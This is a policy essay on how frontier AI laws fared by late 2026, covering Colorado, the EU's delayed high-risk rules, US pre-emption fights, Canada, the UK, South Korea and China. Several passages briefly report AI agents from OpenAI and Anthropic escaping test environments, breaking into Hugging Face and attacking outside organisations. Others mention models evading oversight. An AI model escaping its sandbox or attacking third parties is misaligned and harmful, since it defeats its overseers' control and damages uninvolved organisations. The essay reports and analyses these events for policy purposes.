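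As with California's two frontier AI bills, Colorado legislators dropped duties to prevent harm and kept duties to disclose information, but they did so after the law had been enacted.

Colorado's governor asked for changes when he signed the law, and his working group was formed well over a year before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot have started the rewriting. It may have added urgency, and the freeze removed any benefit of leaving the old text in place. Maltzman and Shipan's finding that complex and divisive laws change sooner fits this case better than theories that attribute repeal to a change of party, since Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in 2024 and 2026. A governor who asks legislators to amend a law as he signs it also gives its opponents an unusually clear signal.

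### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The most important change concerned the high-risk rules, which cover AI in listed sensitive settings such as hiring and education. Their requirements include risk management, good-quality data, documentation and human oversight. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

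Companies normally show that they meet such requirements by following *harmonised standards*, but the necessary standards were not ready. These technical documents turn a general duty into specific steps. For example, if the law requires a system to be accurate, a standard can describe how to measure accuracy and record the result.

The Commission proposed a flexible start date. The rules would apply six or 12 months, depending on the type of system, after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

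| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The process took eight months, compared with three years for the AI Act. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because without a deal the rules would have applied on the original date, and this pressure helped those who wanted to delay the law.

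The omnibus changed obligations as well as dates. The Commission wanted to abolish companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but Parliament kept a softer version. Legislators also gave somewhat larger companies the privileges that small ones had, including simpler documentation, and moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery into separate machinery rules.

They also made parts of the AI Act stricter. They banned AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. They gave the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, powers to inspect premises and sole responsibility for many systems that a developer builds on its own model. Gravey and Jordan found the same mixture in environmental law. But their method would not capture the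 biggest change, the postponed start date, because it has no category for postponements.

### Why one part of the AI Act started on time

The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose AI rules. Those rules had applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The same institutions decided both timetables within the same law, so differences between the rules probably explain why only one timetable changed.

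The official explanation for the delay is missing standards, and the Commission's proposed trigger shows that it took the problem seriously. Developers of general-purpose models had no harmonised standards either, but they had a code of practice. The AI Office had organised its drafting and most frontier developers had signed it, so they knew what the Commission would accept. Having usable instructions in time mattered more than having standards.

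The number of firms affected may also have mattered, though it cannot explain the outcome alone. Only a small group of companies develops the most powerful models, while the high-risk rules cover software makers, employers, schools and banks in every member state, which gives more firms a reason to lobby their own governments. But the AI Act's transparency rules bind many firms too, and they also started on 2 August. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots must now tell users they are talking to AI, and companies must label deepfakes. Legislators delayed only one part of these rules, giving existing generators of synthetic content four extra months to add machine-readable marks.

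Differences in existing practice better explain what happened to all three sets of rules. Leading developers were already testing their models for severe risks and publishing safety policies. Some companies already labelled AI-generated content, and more than 180 organisations signed a code for the transparency rules. But many firms that the high-risk rules would cover had never put their software through a comparable assessment.

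The rules also differed in who would enforce them. The AI Office had been preparing for two years, but the high-risk rules depend largely on national authorities, which were behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

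| | General-purpose AI rules | Transparency rules | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions ready | Code of practice | Code of practice | Standards missing |
| Firms bound | Few | Very many | Many |
| Fit with existing practice | Close for leading developers | Partial | Weak for many firms |
| Enforcer ready | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |
| Start | On time | Mostly on time | Postponed |

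Readiness and existing practice therefore explain the contrast better than the number of firms does. The two are hard to separate, because instructions are easier to write for things companies already do. Readiness is also partly a political choice, because governments that wanted the high-risk rules to start on time could have appointed their authorities sooner.

Public alarm came too late to save the general-purpose rules. Parliament backed the new timetable in June 2026, before OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

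### Does delay repair a law or dismantle it?

Defenders of the EU's delay have a good case. If the high-risk rules had started without standards or regulators, careful companies would have spent money guessing what the law required, while careless ones would have faced little risk of punishment. A chaotic start could have discredited the law. Nearly all the high-risk duties remain in the text, and legislators rejected the flexible trigger, so slow work on standards can't automatically postpone them.

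The omnibus still weakens the high-risk rules in practice, because each month of delay lets more systems qualify for an existing exemption for older systems. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a particular type of system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years. The exemption should have less effect on software that companies redesign often.

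Delay also changes incentives. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money that its slower competitors saved, so it may wait next time. Opponents have another 16 months to ask for deeper cuts. Colorado legislators also had time to fix their law after postponing it, and they removed its central duties during that time.

So far, the EU's postponement looks more like an attempt to make the law workable than to weaken it, because legislators changed the dates far more than the duties. If standards appear and member states appoint regulators before December 2027, the delay will have achieved what its defenders promised. A second postponement, or a proposal to cut the duties, would suggest that the missing standards were only part of the reason for the delay.

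### Enforcing the general-purpose AI rules

The Commission began enforcing the general-purpose AI rules cautiously. For the first year it could not penalise anyone, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls its approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about how they assess and reduce severe risks.

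The AI Office can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to correct a problem and impose fines. According to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, it can restrict a model's access to the European market as well. The Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could help the rules gain some of the beneficiaries they otherwise lack, especially smaller companies that need accurate information about the models they use.

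The office has limited capacity. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

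In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

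An investigation would test how far the AI Act reaches, because the act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed the act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission might have no power over a dangerous model until the developer puts it on the market. A court could therefore narrow the general-purpose AI rules considerably without legislators amending them.

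## Why has the US Congress not passed a frontier AI law?

By August 2026 the EU was enforcing rules on the most powerful AI models, and California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI safety laws. Congress had not passed one by early December, although members of both parties had drafted bills and several leading developers were asking for a federal law. The main obstacle is *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law.

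### The bargain over state law

The White House and much of the AI industry want one national rule to replace state AI laws. Some legislators and safety groups would accept that only in exchange for strong federal requirements, and others would not accept it at all.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. New York requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours. If Congress gave them 15 days, they would still have to meet New York's deadline under a federal floor, but could take 15 days everywhere under a ceiling.

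Supporters of the state laws would rather have no federal law than a weak one that overrides New York's, while the White House would rather have none than a strict one. Inaction, which requires no votes, is therefore the second choice of both sides.

The scope of pre-emption makes a deal harder. The three states' frontier laws resemble one another, so replacing only those would save developers little. Industry would gain far more from displacing the many state laws on chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes. But a bill that displaced those laws would draw opposition from unions, consumer groups and children's campaigners, who might otherwise have ignored a law about catastrophic risk.

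### A moratorium without federal duties

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority. To fit the moratorium into the budget rules, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made it a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, arguing that it would leave children and artists unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

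There was less agreement in the Senate than the vote suggests, as was also true of the European Parliament's vote against software patents. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. The vote is still good evidence that pre-emption with no federal duties in return lacked a majority, even in a Republican-controlled Senate.

Supporters of pre-emption failed again that autumn, when they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list risked losing some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

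An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the federal government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law that a state law could conflict with. The federal government supported xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, but California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

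### The House draft: strong duties for three years of pre-emption

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first detailed attempt at a trade, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework covering the theft of model weights, serious incidents, and risks from using models internally, including a model evading oversight.

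The draft's revenue threshold and definition of a catastrophe matched California's, but the draft went further on audits and fines. It required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and set fines of up to $1 million a day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. A developer that left a violation uncorrected for 90 days could have owed $90 million.

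In return, for three years the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it.

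Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. His group had started advertising against it in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of their colleagues had helped release it.

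This ceiling would have set stricter duties than any state's existing law. The critics' better argument was that, for the next three years, states could not have responded to new risks in how companies build models. The line between development and use is also hard to draw. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and a developer could comply only by retraining its model, the developer would argue that the state was regulating development. The state would reply that it was regulating a product. Courts could take most of the three years to decide.

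In July Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The sponsors were still promoting it in September, but Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, indicated that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections.

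### The Senate draft: a power to block models

Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were discussing duties closer to those of California's vetoed SB 1047. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The federal government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon.

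The negotiators were Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat). They disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

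Before the August recess, Cruz had already cancelled one *markup*, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress.

The table compares the two drafts with the plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November.

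| | House draft, June | Senate draft, September | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety framework and audits twice a year | Duty of care; form of testing disputed | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and a wait before a new model helps build the next |
| Enforcer | State attorneys general keep a role | Federal government, subject to the courts | Federal government |
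| Sanction | Up to $1 million a day | Release blocked | Training or release blocked |
| State laws | Laws on model development displaced for three years | No state enforcement on certain severe risks | Anthropic opposes pre-emption unless federal rules are rigorous |
| Position in early December 2026 | Followed by the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law | Talks stalled in September, no law | A company's proposal, not a bill |

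Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

### Coalitions and campaign money

Neither party has a settled position. Republicans Trump and Johnson oppose strict rules, but Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said development must slow down. Democrats agree more on the urgency of acting than on what to do. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a Senate committee with power to demand evidence to a ban on superintelligence, backed by Bernie Sanders, that would carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

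Among developers, OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, suspects that OpenAI's real aim is to stop states from regulating. Support for a draft that pre-empts state law doesn't show whether the company wants federal rules or only wants to escape state ones.

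Both sides also funded campaign groups for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. These figures are early commitments, not the groups' total spending by November.

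The better-funded side does not seem to have won. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. That fits the lobbying research, which found that money was a weak predictor of success. However, Democrats won both chambers by wide margins, so a group that backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful whatever it spent.

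The AI industry's political spending can also hurt the candidates it supports. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said his party should make that spending a campaign issue (Curi 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

Accounts differ on how much AI mattered to voters. Sanders called it a major campaign issue all over the country, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) finds that it was rarely the main one. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A figure that high usually means the question left out the hard choices. People who want California's disclosure rules and people who want a ban on superintelligence would both have said yes.

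### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture.

Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Amodei's November plan asked Congress for binding rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after his first call.

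Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large developers can absorb and small ones cannot. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as the House draft did with its $500 million threshold, so the start-up would pay nothing. But Sacks also has in mind the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use, and safety advocates warn that people can strip the safeguards from models they download. Exempting small models would leave that risk unaddressed, while including them would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

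The case for Amodei's plan is that a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so each may keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A law can solve that problem because it binds everyone. This is a reason to doubt Sacks and Johnson, who both say that developers who want to slow down can do so without Congress, though Anthropic did delay the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The plan would also restrict Anthropic, but that does not disprove capture, since a company can gain from a rule that hurts its rivals more.

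A better test is whether Anthropic would accept strict federal rules without pre-emption. Its record is mixed. In October it circulated a draft bill that included pre-emption, although it had broadly opposed pre-emption before. One of its senior policy officials then withdrew support for parts of the bill. Curi reports that this increased distrust in Washington. White House officials were already annoyed that Amodei had attended the September meeting without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused security incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

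The charge can be politically effective even if it is wrong, because it gives opponents a reason to dismiss the companies' support. Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53 in California, but in Washington the president's opposition has so far mattered more, which is consistent with research by Baumgartner and colleagues.

### What the Democratic majorities change

From January 2027 Democrats will choose committee chairs, schedule votes and have the power to demand documents and testimony from AI companies. Johnson and Cruz will no longer decide whether a frontier bill gets a hearing. A bare moratorium on state laws will have almost no chance of passing, because Democratic leaders would have to bring it to a vote. Democrats can also try to attach AI requirements to a defence or spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto.

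The vote count is less favourable in the Senate. Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). Even if all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60 and eleven to override a veto in the Senate. Some Democrats would probably oppose a ban on superintelligence before any Republicans came to support it.

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, wants to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies cannot stall bills indefinitely. He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). New procedures could bring bills to a vote sooner, but the president could still veto the bills.

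Committees can also obstruct each other. The Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, which has its own AI safety researchers, while a different committee oversees the national laboratories, which belong mainly to the Energy Department. The dispute over who should test models is therefore partly about which committee will supervise the testing. Hickenlooper suggests a select committee on AI, and Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both chambers. Such committees can investigate but usually cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would keep their claims to jurisdiction over AI.

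In their November proposals, the Democrats also ask for more than earlier drafts did and offer industry less. Van Hollen wants compulsory independent evaluation and liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Hickenlooper would consider banning *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop more capable successors on their own. In his letter, he does not offer to pre-empt state law. If a federal law has no pre-emption clause, stricter state laws normally remain in force unless a developer cannot obey both.

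That approach would satisfy the safety groups that opposed the June draft, but it would remove the main thing Trump wants from a federal law. Basu thought agreement almost unimaginable before early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Smith is more hopeful that the midterms could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. A deal is most plausible if Democrats offer pre-emption in exchange for duties that Trump would otherwise veto, and they can ask for more than Trahan could in June.

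### Were the 2026 incidents a focusing event?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other developers later disclosed incidents of their own. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within a few years. These events had the features of a focusing event, and they prompted legislators who had not worked on AI before to get involved.

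The attacks clearly changed what legislators talked about. Hawley and Blumenthal cited them when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also describes renewed interest in a bill from a Democrat and a Republican that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch". As with the GDPR and the AI Act, legislators already had drafts to build on.

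The Senate talks stalled in the same month that alarm about AI peaked. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and House members went home. After mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde in May 2022, Congress took about a month to pass the first major gun safety law in decades, with President Biden's support. Solender counts it among several bipartisan laws that followed crises, but the president supported all of them, so they are weak evidence about what Congress would pass after a crisis without that support.

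It is also too early to conclude that the incidents failed as a focusing event. The GDPR passed almost three years after Snowden's disclosures. In the United States, the pending bills expire in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and attention would have to last or return after another incident. The incidents may already have affected which harms a future law would treat as serious. Anthropic's October draft defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths, much as California does, and the definition drew a backlash. Congress was alarmed by models breaking into other companies' computers, which would seldom meet that definition.

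## What happened to AI bills in other countries?

Neither Canada nor the United Kingdom has passed a frontier AI safety law, even though a government with a majority in either country largely decides what its legislature votes on. Neither country has an equivalent of the 60 Senate votes and presidential signature that most bills in the US Congress need. During a constitutional crisis, South Korea passed a law that places duties on developers of very large models.

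### Canada: a bill that never left committee

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained two privacy acts. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, keep records and disclose key information, or face fines and criminal charges. The original text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so a company that made software for banks could not tell from the bill whether it had to comply.

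Canada's economic development department, which also promotes the AI industry, drafted the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) without first consulting the public. The parliamentary committee that studied the bill heard 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs, according to Attard-Frost (2025) in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*. Many objected that the bill's duties were vague, and unions and human rights groups also objected that it protected people too little.

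In November 2023, 17 months after introducing the bill, the government sent the committee the full text of its amendments. The amendments defined seven high-impact uses: employment decisions, access to services, biometrics, online content moderation, health care, courts and policing (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). They also added duties for general-purpose systems. Developers would have had to comply only once a system was on the market, so dangerous behaviour during internal testing would have fallen outside the act.

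The amendments addressed the main complaint but did not settle the dispute. A lawyer quoted by Tech Newsday thought Bill C-27 needed such changes to win broader support from business. But in March 2024 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) still objected to the definition of high-impact systems, including the category of "services". A public sector union called the amended bill "deeply flawed" for other reasons. The committee had already spent months on the old text and now had to consider a substantially different one.

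On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session and kills its unfinished bills. The committee was still going through Bill C-27 clause by clause, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The House of Commons could have voted to revive the bill after its scheduled return on 24 March, but the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election the day before.

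Trudeau did not resign over AI, so the prorogation was partly bad luck for AIDA. It also ended other bills, including one on online harms, as the law firm Fasken notes. But AIDA was vulnerable because it had moved so slowly. Bill C-27 had failed to leave committee in the previous 20 months, and it still needed approval from the committee, the full House and the Senate. An election was due by October 2025, so even without the prorogation the bill would have had only about nine more months.

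The government's lack of a majority also slowed the bill. Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer, told IAPP that the bill failed much more because of committee delays meant to deny the government a "win" than because of Trudeau's resignation. If he is right, clearer drafting alone would not have been enough to get AIDA passed.

Ontario's Bill 194, which sets rules for the use of AI by public bodies such as hospitals and the police, became law in six months in 2024, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?*. It may have passed quickly because it was narrower than AIDA, Canada's federal AI bill, and put few direct duties on private companies, or because the provincial government had a majority. Comparing the two bills can't show which explanation is right.

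### Canada's partial successor

Carney's government has split up the subjects that Bill C-27 combined. In June 2026 it published an AI strategy and introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The safety bill, C-34, would ban social media accounts for children under 16 and require companies behind AI chatbots to act responsibly. These companies would need procedures for conversations about suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. The bill is aimed at harm to users, so it is not a substitute for AIDA or a frontier AI safety law.

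Bill C-34 also repeats one of AIDA's weaknesses by leaving key decisions to others. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts roughly 50 that it leaves to the cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told the House of Commons that a regulator should write the guidelines for exempting platforms from the ban. *Regulator First, Rules Later* (Geist, 2026) calls this approach "a bug, not a feature". The approach does let a regulator update technical rules without a new act, but opponents can claim the worst about a rule that has not been written, and a later cabinet can weaken it without asking Parliament.

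Hearings on C-34 were due to start in the week of 16 November. During the October debate, a Conservative member cited a government estimate that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin its work (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). If C-34 passes, there will therefore be a long gap between adoption and full operation, like the one in which Colorado's AI law failed.

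### United Kingdom: a promise without a bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. The new government repeated the promise in the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation, but it has not introduced the bill.

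Ministers' reasons for delaying the bill have changed. In early 2025 they held it back, reportedly to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration. By that summer they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Broadening the bill would also have drawn opposition from musicians and publishers, who were already fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI. Few of them had a stake in rules against catastrophic risk.

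In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, the British government acknowledged that its current rules might not be enough for more capable AI, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A month later, the government was still struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

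On 6 December Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, that Reynolds opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Days earlier, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become normal.

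Reynolds's argument is weaker for access to AI products sold in Britain. Suppose a developer earns £200 million a year in profit from British customers and a safety law would cost it £20 million. Leaving the market would cost it ten times as much as complying. The threat to leave is also less credible because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice instead of withdrawing their models. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, but these companies already carry out the main duties in most frontier laws. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

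Developers let the UK government's AI Security Institute test some models early, and they could end that arrangement without losing customers. According to Constantin, officials fear that the institute could lose this access if a new regulator is created. Ministers who value early testing therefore have a reason to avoid even a mild law, unless it guarantees access.

The government may still get some of these powers another way. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power is compatible with what Reynolds said, because it would not oblige every developer to submit a model for testing. Ministers would decide case by case whether to risk a dispute with a developer.

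Britain shows how a law can stall without opposition in the legislature. A company that wants to stop such a law has to persuade a few ministers rather than hundreds of MPs, and no vote records who changed their mind. The government's large majority also makes the outcome unusually easy to reverse, because a prime minister who wanted the law could probably pass it within a year.

### South Korea: adopted on time, enforced gently

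South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Twelve days earlier, the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol over his attempt to impose martial law. Unlike a Canadian prime minister, a Korean president cannot cancel the legislature's unfinished bills. An earlier AI bill had expired in May 2024, when the previous Assembly's four-year term ended, but the new Assembly was only seven months into its term.

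Both main parties had reasons to support the act. It merged 19 bills, and much of it promotes the industry, such as by supporting research and data centres. It also requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. Companies that disliked these duties still got government support and a single set of rules.

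Developers of very large models have extra duties. A government decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, the same as in California, and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties were easy for Korean companies to accept because their models were far smaller when the Assembly voted.

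The penalties are very light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If a developer neglects its risk management, the ministry must first order it to comply and can fine the developer only if it disobeys.

The act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. One legislator had proposed postponing its regulatory duties for three years, but the Assembly did not do so. The ministry promised, however, not to impose fines for at least a year. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business praised the ministry's emphasis on guidance as a model for other countries, which is unsurprising from a company the act regulates.

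South Korea kept the start date but suspended the penalties, whereas the EU moved the start date of its high-risk rules. Under the Korean approach, companies have duties to prepare for and regulators can learn from real cases. But a careless company saves money for as long as the ministry keeps its promise not to impose fines. Whether fines begin in 2027 will be better evidence of the act's durability than the fact that it took effect on time.

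Companies still have trouble working out what the act requires. At an event in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear who had which duties, and that the act lacked procedures for compensating people when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

Legislators are already trying to rewrite the act. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 they introduced nine amending bills, which 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, summarises. They pull in different directions:

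- One would let the state designate and supervise models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.
- A third would drop the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple edits, such as correcting colours.
- A fourth would add software that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list.

By early August, seven of the nine bills were in committee, so they show what some legislators want but not whether the Assembly will agree. An earlier set of amendments took effect on 21 July. Under these amendments, public bodies should consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have difficulty using AI get additional support, according to the Korean newspaper Edaily (2026). Neither change weakened the duties on large models.

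### China: narrow rules first

China has regulated AI mainly through rules that government agencies can issue without a vote in the national legislature. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on synthetic images and voices in January 2023, on generative AI services in August 2023 and on labelling AI content in September 2025. Public chatbots must normally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The rules deal more with political content, fraud and social order than with loss of control over a model.

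China's rules on generative AI took effect only four months after they were drafted, but the agencies still weakened them in that time. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could guarantee. The final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Chinese companies and researchers had criticised the draft, and economic agencies joined the internet regulator in issuing the final text. Companies can therefore get rules weakened without elections or open lobbying, by working through officials whose job is to promote growth.

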